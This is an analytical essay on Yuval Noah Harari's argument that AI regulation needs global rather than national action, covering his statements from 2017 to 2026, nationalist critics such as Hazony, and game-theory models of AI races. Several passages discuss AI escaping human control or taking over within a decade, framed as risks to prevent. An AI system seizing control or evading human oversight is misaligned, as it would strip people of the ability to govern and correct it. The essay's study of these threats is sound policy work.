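# Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is a global problem nationalism cannot solve

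## What Harari said, and how the claim has changed since 2018

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He first specialised in medieval and military history, according to his university staff page, *Prof. Yuval Noah Harari*, and became famous in the 2010s with *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, two popular books on the past and possible future of the human species. Since at least 2017 he has argued that artificial intelligence is one of a few problems that no country can deal with alone, and that the revival of nationalism therefore comes at a bad time. The argument grows out of an older interest in cooperation, which the host Ezra Klein called Harari's "one major topic" in the New York Times podcast conversation *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026).

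Most readers met the argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which Harari published in August 2018. Its chapter on nationalism is subtitled "Global problems need global answers". The problems are nuclear war, ecological collapse (Harari often says climate change) and technological disruption, his term for the dangers of AI and bioengineering. He holds that each could threaten civilisation on its own, and that they will probably make one another worse.

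### The wording

"AI is a global problem nationalism cannot solve" is a paraphrase. The closest published wording is from a journalist, Worrall (2018), who wrote in the introduction to a National Geographic interview, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, that Harari had explained "why nationalism cannot solve the global issues facing us".

Harari made an early version of the claim in a New Statesman essay, *The age of disorder* (Harari, 2017). He repeated it while promoting his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, to Worrall and to Heriyanto of The Jakarta Post (*'21 Lessons' from data, meditation to AI and 'Black Mirror'*, 2018). The same year, he set it out at length for The Economist in *We need a post-liberal order now*. He gave an interview to Euronews in 2019, which Churm wrote up in *A.I. is as threatening as climate change and nuclear war*. The best-known version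 comes from his speech to the World Economic Forum at Davos, which the Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (Harari, 2020).

| Date | Occasion | Harari's words |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Statesman essay (Harari) | "the nation state is the wrong framework to address the threat" |
| 20 July 2018 | Jakarta Post interview (Heriyanto) | "They cannot be solved by any single nation, by any single government" |
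| August 2018 | *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* | "global existential threats that no nation can solve on its own" |
| 14 September 2018 | National Geographic interview (Worrall) | "you cannot solve any of these problems on a national basis" |
| 2018 | Economist essay (Harari) | "no nation can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) or bioengineering single-handedly" |
| May 2019 | Euronews interview (Churm) | "three existential threats that cannot be solved on the national level" |
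| January 2020 | Davos speech (Harari) | "no nation can regulate AI and bioengineering by itself" |

All of these lines concern nations or action at the national level, not nationalism as a political outlook. Even if no state can regulate AI alone, it follows that nationalism cannot solve the problem only if nationalists refuse to make binding agreements with other countries, and Harari does not think they have to refuse. He made a more modest claim to Heriyanto, saying that nationalist and isolationist politics troubled him because they might keep humankind from finding any solution. On that reading, nationalism is an obstacle, and how large an obstacle depends on how nationalist governments behave.

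Harari sometimes attacks nationalism directly. In *Are politicians doing enough to prepare the world for the 21st Century?*, an interview for the book by its publisher, Penguin, he said that "the nostalgic fantasies of nationalism and religion will not solve the big problems". He said that politicians in the United States, Britain, Russia, India, Poland and his own Israel were promising a return to a golden past, and that old stories offer no guidance on genetics or computers because the people who wrote them knew nothing of either. This objection concerns a lack of ideas rather than problems that cross borders, so a nationalist could answer it by offering new ideas.

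Harari was also arguing against Donald Trump, who told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2018 that Americans rejected the ideology of globalism and embraced "the doctrine of patriotism". At Davos in January 2020, Harari said that leaders "like the US president" who present nationalism and globalism as a choice were making a dangerous mistake. The sentence about regulating AI is part of that reply, and he offered it as what people should tell any leader who says "My Country First!"

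### The essay of 2017

Harari published most of the chapter's reasoning in the New Statesman in 2017, a year before the book came out, and some sentences are the same in both. The essay gives more of his reasoning than the later interviews do.

Harari begins by explaining why large loyalties exist. For most of history, he says, people lived in groups of a few dozen, and they became attached to millions of strangers only when this solved a problem that a tribe could not. He gives the examples of Egypt, which formed to manage the Nile, and China, which formed to restrain the Yellow River. Nations later brought terrible wars, but they also brought security, schools and health services, and people accepted the trade-off. Nuclear weapons then made war between nations more dangerous. Harari concludes that nations, like the tribes before them, now face problems too large for them to solve. Since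 nobody can undo the global ecology or global science, and undoing the global economy would be ruinous, he argues that "the only solution is to globalise politics".

Harari distinguishes between the three threats. He says nuclear war is so obvious a danger that even ardent nationalists must take notice, and he credits the Cold War powers with having risen to the challenge. In his account, climate change is slow and vague, so it is easy to leave to others, and any government that slows its own economy while others carry on will suffer for it at home. Technology is hard for one country to control because research goes on in many. An American ban on engineering human embryos would not stop North Korean scientists, and if their work gave North Korea an advantage, the United States would be tempted to drop the ban. Harari used this example in 2017 and gave Worrall a similar one in 2018, with China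 in place of North Korea. Both times, he supported the claim that no nation can regulate AI alone with an example from genetics, and brought AI in alongside it.

Harari also wrote that while everybody agrees nuclear war and ecological collapse are bad, people disagree widely about whether to use AI and bioengineering to upgrade human beings or create new forms of life. States negotiating over the climate share an aim and argue about who pays, but states negotiating over AI may not share an aim, which should worry anyone who hopes for a treaty. Harari did not discuss this difference in the Economist essay or at Davos, where he treated the three problems as the same kind of problem with the same remedy.

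In the book chapter, Harari keeps the conclusion but clarifies that globalising politics does not mean establishing a global government, which he calls "a doubtful and unrealistic vision".

### What Harari feared from AI between 2018 and 2020

When Harari was making the claim most often, he had fairly modest AI in mind. At Davos he said he meant "far more primitive AI", not "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans", and that it could still upset the balance between classes and between countries.

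Harari first argued that automation would remove millions of jobs. New ones would appear, but a 50-year-old truck driver might not manage to become a software engineer, and would have to retrain again when that job vanished too. People who failed to do this would form what he called a "useless class", meaning useless to the economic and political system. Countries that led in AI could also dominate others, as the first industrial powers did when they conquered much of the world in the nineteenth century. If automation made textiles cheaper to produce in California than in Mexico, Mexico would lose its place in the world economy. And if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing held the complete medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in a country, that country might become a "data colony", which outsiders could control without sending soldiers.

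Surveillance was his other large fear. He summed it up in a mock equation, B × C × D = AHH, in which biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack" humans. By this he meant knowing people better than they know themselves, and so being able to predict and steer them. He asked his audience to imagine North Koreans wearing bracelets that report what they feel while the leader speaks. He also warned about autonomous weapons, the main AI example in the Economist essay of something that a ban by the European Union alone would not stop.

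In almost all of these scenarios, people do the harm. A dictator reads the bracelets, a firm closes the factory, or an army builds the weapon. Harari explained this focus to Heriyanto. He said that films about robot uprisings confuse intelligence, the ability to solve problems, with consciousness, the ability to feel. He thought computers were on their way to becoming more intelligent than people, but nothing suggested that they were becoming conscious, so he worried about unemployment and dictatorship instead.

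Harari had already raised the possibility of humans losing control by 2020. In the New Statesman he wrote that an AI more intelligent than humans might be given control of weapons and crucial decisions, "with potentially calamitous consequences". At Davos he predicted that authority would pass from people to algorithms because people would keep asking algorithms what to do. In this account, people lose control without AI seizing it. He gave the example of the financial system, which he said perhaps one percent of people understood in 2020 and nobody would understand in a couple of decades.

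In these years Harari wanted global rules on dangerous technologies and a global safety net for workers displaced by AI. He also wanted voters to ask candidates what they would do about AI. He had told Heriyanto that he saw no difference between Democrats and Republicans on the subject, since neither party had a policy.

In 2019 Harari and his husband, Itzik Yahav, founded Sapienship, whose main goal, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is to focus public conversation on the most important global challenges. The World Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*, lists these as technological disruption, ecological collapse and the nuclear threat, the same three as in the book but with technology first. *Sapienship Herausforderungen* (Landl, 2022), a copy of Sapienship's statement posted on an Austrian peace website in August 2022, lists "global war" last and includes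 the question of who will take responsibility for the effects of AI, information technology and bioengineering. More recent descriptions focus on how Sapienship pursues its goal. The university calls it a social impact company with projects in entertainment and education, and *Yuval Noah Harari*, a profile on the website of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, mentions research and "projects in the field of storytelling".

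### From tool to agent

Harari's fears about AI changed after the arrival of programs that can write. In his 2023 Economist essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, he wrote that people had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means, but that the new danger to civilisation came from "an unexpected direction", the machines' ability to produce language. By the time of his 2024 book *Nexus*, he was calling AI "an alien agent" rather than a tool, a description that appears at the top of his Noema magazine interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*.

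He explained the distinction in *Yuval Noah Harari*, a July 2026 interview by Jiménez Barca (2026) for the Spanish newspaper El País. An agent makes decisions, he said, whereas a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, and nuclear energy cannot decide whether to light a city or destroy one. A drone with AI could choose which building to hit, and an AI weapon might even invent a weapon nobody had thought of. As evidence that AI can be inventive, he cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a style of play new to humans.

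AlphaGo won its match two years before *21 Lessons* and four years before Harari told Davos to set aside the idea of a robot rebellion, so the match alone cannot explain why he changed his mind, though the language models probably can. His new view is consistent with his old distinction between intelligence and consciousness. Something that decides and invents can take control without feeling anything, and the 2026 warnings don't depend on machines becoming conscious.

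On 5 October 2026 Harari spoke in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the event's host published an edited extract, The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He called the present potentially the most important moment in the evolution of life, and said that AI was unlike the atom bomb or the printing press because "AIs are agents, not tools". He knew of no case, in history or in evolution, of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one; chickens do not control humans. (The comparison holds between species. Among humans, less clever people command cleverer ones every day, through institutions, and whether institutions could hold an AI in the same way is the very thing in dispute.)

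Harari has moved away from the list of three. In 2019 Churm reported that Harari thought AI as great a threat as climate change and nuclear war. By 2026 he was contrasting AI with nuclear energy, his example of a power that stays in human hands. That makes AI a different kind of danger, though not necessarily a likelier or deadlier one than nuclear war. He had spoken at Davos on three challenges in 2020, but his session there in January 2026, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), was on AI alone.

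Harari's timetable has shortened. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, which InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reported in Ukrainian, he thought it quite likely on current trends that AI would surpass humans within ten years and take control, but not inevitable if states began to act. He also discussed the financial system again, in a part of the interview that ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) carried in Russian. He had once expected humans to lose their understanding of finance in a couple of decades, and he now expected it in ten years. He thought AI would be running the system by then, and that nobody would be able to tell a president what had happened after a crash.

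Harari's demand has narrowed along with his fear. Asked in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said that this was "obviously not what we advocate", since existing systems can do much good in medicine and transport. He opposes the race to superintelligence, AI that would far outstrip human abilities. The joint appeals he has signed have also shifted somewhat. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute's statement of October 2025, which he also signed, is closer to his London answer. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

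Harari still complains about nationalism, though in a new form. In 2018 he asked how Brexit would help to regulate AI, and said every minute that Britain and the EU spent on Brexit was a minute lost. In 2026 his example was Elon Musk, who had told The Economist that AI would take over within ten years and had also worried that Muslim immigration would bring civil war to Britain within twenty. Harari called this nonsense, because anyone who believes the first prediction has no reason to worry about the second. He also leaves room for individual countries to act. The Week's 2025 headline *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* quotes him, and the remark follows from his older warning about data colonies.

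Harari's account of who is racing has changed more. In his 2018 Economist essay, the racers were countries, each developing a dangerous technology because it distrusted the others. In 2026 he directs much of his anger at company heads who excuse themselves from responsibility by saying the outcome is inevitable. According to the standfirst of *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian magazine Mladina, he explains why humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. This focus on companies is harder to reconcile with the claim that no nation can regulate AI by itself. Unlike a rival state, which answers to nobody, a company answers to the government of the country it works in. The US government could restrain American firms without China's agreement, whatever it then had to fear from Chinese firms.

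## What Harari means by nationalism and by global cooperation

Harari regards nationalism as one of the best stories people have ever come up with, though readers often take him for an opponent of it. His argument about AI depends on this favorable view, because he wants humankind to repeat on a larger scale what nations have already done.

### Care for strangers

When Klein and Harari spoke in May 2026, Harari said that nationalism at its core means caring about a large number of people one has never met. An Israeli does not know most of the country's ten million people, but pays taxes for their schools and hospitals and may risk death to defend them. Harari accepts that this feeling sometimes turns into hatred of foreigners. He holds that nationalism can exist without the hatred, but not without the love for insiders. By this definition, he called Benjamin Netanyahu the worst enemy of Israeli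 nationalism because he had divided Israelis against one another more than anyone else in the country's history.

Harari thinks democracy usually depends on this feeling. In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, a 2024 interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, he said that "in most cases, nationalism is a precondition for democracy". Every state contains many tribes, and if nothing unites them, each will fight for its own interests. A country like that can't function as a democracy, though a dictator can run it.

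He had already warned in *21 Lessons* that a world without nationalism would probably fall into "tribal chaos", and had contrasted Sweden, Germany and Switzerland with Afghanistan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yael Tamir, a former Israeli education minister who has written two books in defence of nationalism, cited this passage in The Japan Times (2018). She thought Harari had stacked the deck by starting from nuclear, ecological and technological dangers. Had he started from inequality, weak government and social division, he might have reached a very different verdict on nationalism. (The contrast between Sweden and Somalia does not settle what causes what, since a state that works also gives its citizens a reason to feel attached to it.)

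Many nationalists mean something else by the word. Yoram Hazony, an Israeli political philosopher and the best-known defender of nationalism in these debates, defines it in *The Liberty of Nations* (2018) as the theory that the best political order is a world of diverse, independent, self-governing nations. Harari is describing a feeling, while Hazony is describing a doctrine about who should rule. A person who loves her compatriots might gladly let foreign inspectors into her country's data centres if that made everyone safer. Under Hazony's doctrine, the country would give up some independence by admitting them, and independence is what nationalism is supposed to protect. Harari's claim that nationalism and globalism do not contradict each other is right about the feeling but does not address Hazony's doctrine.

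### Shared rules without a world government

At Davos in 2020, Harari said that "good nationalists must be also globalists". He reasoned that nationalists want their compatriots to be safe, and that this safety now depends partly on what foreigners do, so nationalists have to cooperate with them. The argument requires only that the dangers cross borders and that cooperation can reduce them, so nationalists don't have to love foreigners to accept it.

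Harari uses "globalism" to mean a commitment to some global rules. He says this does not require a global government, unlimited immigration or giving up national traditions. Much of the work would happen inside each country, as politicians and voters gave global problems more weight. In 2018, he wanted voters to ask candidates about nuclear war, climate change and AI, and finally about the best and worst ways the world might look in 2040.

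Harari may once have wanted global government rather than just cooperation. One World Trust's *Is Yuval Harari really against global democracy and global government* quotes a 2012 edition of his first bestseller, in which he asked whether it wouldn't be "simpler for a single global government" to protect the rights of Swedes, Indonesians and Nigerians. The Trust reads this as a call for world government. But Harari was describing what "more and more people believe", and he posed the idea as a question, so he may only have been working out where a trend would lead. Later editions have different text.

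At Davos he also said that the rules would "only regulate the relations between nations". That fairly describes a treaty about borders, but rules on AI would have to go further. Most of the leading systems come from private companies, so limiting what those companies may build means limiting a country's own industry. Harari also wants AI to benefit Mexican textile workers as well as American software engineers, which probably means moving money between countries. He is therefore asking nationalists to accept a good deal more than his modest definition of globalism implies.

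Harari's model for combining nationalism with global cooperation is the football World Cup. France cannot play Croatia unless both accept the same rules, and accepting them doesn't make fans less loyal to their teams. The comparison shows that fierce rivalry and common rules can coexist, but it fails on enforcement. A team that rejects the rules has nobody to play, and FIFA, football's governing body, can expel it. FIFA suspended Russia within days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia kept its permanent seat and veto on the UN Security Council. A great power that rejects rules on AI can keep building AI, and may gain an advantage by doing so.

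The laws of football also favour no team, but a cap on the most powerful AI systems would affect the leading country differently from the one catching up. The two would probably want different caps. Harari conceded that agreeing on technology would be "much more difficult than football", though not impossible.

### The argument about loyalty

Harari's reason for thinking it possible is a story about how loyalties grow. Harari sketched it in his New Statesman essay in 2017 and expanded it for The Economist a year later. It goes roughly as follows:

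1. People easily become loyal to small groups, and most of us cannot properly know more than about 150 people, a figure he takes from the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar.
2. Loyalty to millions came later, in answer to problems too big for a tribe. Villagers along the Yellow River, for instance, shifted some of their loyalty from local clans to a much bigger nation.
3. The three threats now put nations where the tribes once were.
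4. People should therefore shift some of their loyalty to humankind, and keep the rest for their families, professions and countries.
5. This is feasible. Common enemies forge common identities, and humankind has three of them. The hardest part is also over, since getting people to care about 100 million strangers was harder than getting from there to 8 billion.

Few people would dispute that we take easily to small groups, but Harari's account of the Yellow River is more doubtful. Rulers unified China by conquest and built dykes and canals with conscripted labour. Villagers probably came under the state first and felt loyal to it later, if at all. In that case the river is a precedent for an empire imposing a solution, which is not what Harari wants for the world. He does argue that force alone cannot make large numbers of people cooperate, so even an emperor needs a story that his subjects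 believe. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show that the loyalty came before the state.

Even if the three problems are too big for any one nation, it doesn't follow that people need a new loyalty. At Davos, Harari argued for cooperation from love of country alone. In the Economist essay, he says that agreements between foreign leaders saved him from dying in a nuclear war when he was eleven. That year, 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and neither man had to put humankind before his country to do it. A wider loyalty would matter more when interests diverge and a government has to accept a loss so that others avoid a worse one. Harari admits that loyalties will sometimes collide, but beyond saying "Life is difficult. Deal with it," he offers no rule for those cases.

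I doubt that the three threats can serve as a common enemy, at least in the way Harari described in 2018. He suggested that if politicians can unite Americans by shouting that Mexicans will take their jobs, they might unite Americans and Mexicans by shouting that robots will. Yet he also expected automation to bring jobs to California and take them from Mexico. Some Americans would therefore profit from automation, whereas nobody living on the Yellow River profited from its floods.

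His newer fear, that AI will escape human control, is a better basis for a shared identity because nearly everyone would lose. But he told Klein that AIs would at first be loyal to two countries at most, the United States and China, and later probably to neither. Loyal AIs would give those two countries a reason to compete, and by the time AIs threaten everybody, it may be too late to build that shared identity.

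Measured only by population, the step from 100 million people to 8 billion is indeed small, an eightyfold increase compared with the millionfold increase from 100 acquaintances to 100 million strangers. But nations had schools, armies, often a common language, and usually another nation to fight, whereas humankind as a whole has no army and no outsiders to fight.

Harari's model in 2017 was Europe. He quoted a line from "the EU's constitution" about peoples who remain proud of their national identities while they "forge a common destiny". French and Dutch voters rejected that constitution in 2005 and it never came into force. The EU carried on under other treaties, so Europeans did build common institutions, but building loyalty to them has been much harder.

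A reviewer of *21 Lessons* in the New Statesman complained that injunctions like "globalise politics" "die on contact with the reality of our present moment". Tamir argued in The Japan Times that the weakness of individual countries does not prove that another political body can replace them. She added that global cooperation depends on strong states.

Harari's best evidence that cooperation can be built comes from government budgets. He told Bremmer that for most of history at least half of government spending went to the military, and that by the early 21st century the share was about 7 percent worldwide, less than the 10 percent spent on health care. If those figures are right, states greatly reduced the military's share without a world government or much loyalty to humankind, so I take this as better evidence for shared rules than for a new global identity. Harari thinks the trend is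 already reversing, and said in 2024 that military budgets were "skyrocketing".

### The case against friendly fortresses

Harari describes a nationalist plan for the whole world, which he attributes to Steve Bannon, Viktor Orbán, Italy's Northern League and the British Brexiteers. He calls it a network of "walled-but-friendly fortresses". Each nation would keep its own traditions and admit few immigrants. There would be no universal values, but nations would trade peacefully with each other.

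Harari points out that this is still a fairly liberal vision, since it assumes that no nation should dominate the rest. Nineteenth-century liberal nationalists such as Giuseppe Mazzini wanted much the same. Harari objects that people have tried it and it ended in war and genocide. When the Habsburg Empire fell, nobody could find a clear border between Italians and Slovenes, or between Poles and Ukrainians. Each nation also wants a bit more land, security and prosperity at its neighbours' expense, and without universal values and global organisations, nations cannot agree on rules.

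Harari answers isolationists separately, arguing that every economy depends on trade and that trade needs rules. His Chinese-made shirt cost about $5, and he thinks it might have cost ten times as much if Israelis had made it from Israeli materials.

Hazony reads the same history differently. He accepts that border disputes are a real difficulty, but he blames the scale of the First World War on the global ambitions of the British, French and German empires, and says that Hitler wanted to rule the world, not just to unite German-speakers. On this view, imperialism caused the catastrophes, and the way to prevent more of them is a world of independent nations.

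Harari and Hazony both overreach. Drawing national borders does not always lead to war, since Norway and Sweden separated peacefully in 1905, and so did the Czechs and Slovaks in 1993. The years between the world wars were not a clean test of Harari's claim either, because the League of Nations existed throughout them. They show that a weak global organisation can fail, which fits his argument less well. Hazony concedes that the Dutch and English, whose nationalists first developed the idea of stable borders, were brutally conquering peoples in Asia, Africa and the Americas at the time. If every nation that attacks another counts as an empire, no such attack can be blamed on nationalism, by definition.

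### Hazony's reply, and what Harari grants

Hazony argues that free institutions depend on trust. Rulers accept limits on their power, and losers accept election results, only where people already feel bound to one another. That bond comes from a shared language, religion and history of facing enemies together, and it is why people obey laws and pay taxes even when the other party is in power. In his view, free institutions therefore took root in national states such as England and the Netherlands, while only coercion held together multinational states such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

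He thinks that liberal universalism, which plays down national differences and favours free movement, erodes this bond. In the Hoover Institution's *Yoram Hazony Rediscovers Conservatism* (2022), he criticised the post-Cold War attempt to turn liberalism into a single world order. If he is right, Harari's global identity would weaken the bond that makes cooperation possible.

Much of this is close to what Harari says about democracy and tribes, but he and Hazony differ over how large and varied a group the bond can unite. Hazony counts India as a successful national state, although it has more than a billion people, several large religions and over twenty officially recognised languages. That suggests a political community can be much bigger and more mixed than England was, but it falls far short of showing that one could include everybody.

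Hazony also values competition between nations because each nation becomes an experiment in how to live. This argument works well when a failed experiment hurts mainly the people who tried it, but it is much weaker when applied to AI if Harari is right that one country's mistake could harm all the others.

Klein put the nationalist argument to Harari in 2026, naming Hazony, and Harari conceded much of it. He said that politics since 1789 had tried different mixtures of liberty, equality and fraternity, and that every movement that abandoned one had failed. By fraternity he meant the national community. Liberals in recent decades had looked after liberty and equality but "tended to forget fraternity", which proved "untenable". He blamed people who had come to see fraternity mainly as conflict with other nations. He cited Ukraine, where people are fighting for both national survival and liberal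 democracy, as proof that the two still go together.

He did not accept that older loyalties therefore hold people together better. He said that Catholics and Protestants slaughtered one another in the Thirty Years' War, but almost nobody in Germany today cares which church a candidate for chancellor belongs to.

Harari also told Klein that commitments to all humanity do not rule out special commitments to one's nation, just as citizens owe more to their families than to other citizens. In 2018 he had said that people can hold several loyalties at once, but he also wanted to "switch" some of them to a global identity. His later position is less demanding and easier for a nationalist to accept. A weakness of the comparison with families is that a court can intervene when an official gives a public job to his cousin, but no court can reliably do so when a powerful government favours its own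 people at the world's expense.

### Voters and global bodies

*National Conservatism*, a 2022 statement of principles by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues that Hazony helped draft, puts the disagreement more exactly. It accepts trade treaties, defensive alliances and "other common projects" between independent nations. It opposes handing the authority of elected governments to supranational bodies, on the grounds that this weakens representative government and breeds distrust. If an international agency made bad rules on AI, voters could not remove it as they could a national government.

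Harari should take this objection seriously, because he told Klein that a self-correcting mechanism is the most important thing in any large human system, and that elections are the most famous example. A global AI regulator that nobody could vote out would lack such a mechanism.

Harari can reply that he has not asked for such a regulator. Under a treaty, elected governments make the rules, and voters can elect a government that will leave. He can also dispute how much control voters have now. A Mexican voter has no say over a company in San Francisco or a ministry in Beijing, however much their AI affects her, and a treaty might at least give her government some influence. But the right to leave, which keeps a treaty answerable to voters, also lets a powerful country withdraw when the rules begin to harm its interests.

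## The premise that no nation can regulate AI alone

Taken literally, the premise is false, since China, South Korea and several US states already have laws on AI. Harari means something narrower. He thinks a state can't protect itself from the dangers of AI by restraining only its own people. His reason is the arms race, and the argument has five steps:

1. AI offers large military and economic advantages.
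2. A state that restrains itself while its rivals do not will fall behind.
3. No state will accept that, so each one races.
4. In a race, regulation collapses.
5. Only rules that bind all the rivals can therefore work.

In his 2018 Economist essay, Harari considered a ban on killer robots adopted only by the European Union. If European companies stopped making weapons that choose their own targets while Russian companies carried on, Europe would face such weapons without having any, and its generals would soon ask for an exemption. Harari thought that if even one country took such "high-risk high-gain paths", the others would have to follow. The EU has never tested this, because its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

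Harari's companion example, an American ban on genetically engineered babies, got a test of sorts. In November 2018, two months after the essay, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. No government rushed to catch up, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But an edited baby gives a country no advantage for decades, if ever, while a better weapon or hacking tool gives one immediately. How well the argument works therefore depends on the size of the advantage in step 1, which varies greatly between uses of AI.

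Step 4 has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to superintelligence would leave less time to work out how to control it, draw resources away from safety research, and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. Racing also promotes secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what the argument assumes. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their AI or race to develop it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of the states.

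| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival restrains | 4 | 2 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing instead of 1. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back.

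In the assurance game, winning the race is itself dangerous, perhaps because a hurriedly built AI escapes control. Each state now does best by copying its rival. If a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half, meaning the state thinks its rival is more likely to hold back than to race.

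Harari's language suggests both games. The fear of being left behind fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lead is worth having. His warning that "the loser will be humanity" fits the assurance game, in which even a lone racer does worse than it would under mutual restraint. His remark at Davos that it "doesn't really matter who wins" goes further. Taken literally, it implies that a state that restrained itself alone would end up no worse off than one that raced, and so would have no reason to fear being left behind. Governments that race either don't believe the warning or think they could win and survive.

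The difference matters because Harari's remedy is trust. Trust is what states lack in the assurance game, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. Those states would need penalties big enough to outweigh that gain. Harari's remedy therefore works only if governments already regard winning as dangerous or can be persuaded that it is.

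Even then, states might need a lot of trust. The threshold of one half depends on the numbers I chose for the table. If restraining alone meant subjugation, and scored −4 instead of 0, a state would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was at least five in six.

People who want their country to race to AGI usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that its supporters may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

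### What formal models add

The two games leave out governments' choice of how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes that choice in a model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

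Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But lower safety also adds to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is more than 1.

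With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half as much enmity, both choose full safety. Contrary to step 4, then, a race doesn't always make regulation collapse. The damage depends on how much the racers dislike one another, how many there are, and how much cutting corners helps.

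Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival has reason to cut corners. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, though the researchers accept that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

A later model applies similar reasoning to countries and gives more room for restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, considered two states that either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause and make it safe. The key quantity is how bad a state thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. I put numbers into their formulas for two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little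 uncertainty about the technology:

- If a state thinks catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, it races whatever its rival does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, it pauses if its rival pauses and races if its rival races, as in the assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, it pauses even if its rival races.

So whether step 3 holds depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think those beliefs are moving towards restraint, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. I find this only mildly encouraging, since a government can found an institute and keep racing. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also makes pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause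 removes all the risk and that one of the states still gets its superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much gloomier, concluding that fear of coming second will drive both sides to race however large the catastrophe might be. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect whether going first is better than going second. I think the disagreement depends on whether one state's caution makes the world safer. It does if the cautious state might still win the race, but not if a reckless rival is certain to win. Harari's premise is strongest in the second case.

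### Races inside one country

Some of the AI race is between companies under the same government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival labs as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the labs race. A common limit on the computing power they devote to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. If only one lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller.

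The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. The comparison is still useful because it applies Harari's argument to companies instead of countries. If the companies are American, Congress could set a common rule for them. That rule wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which the model doesn't cover.

The US government has so far settled for much less. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

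### European rules outside Europe

The EU has tried harder to regulate, and its rules can reach well beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Bradford's conditions for the effect include a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

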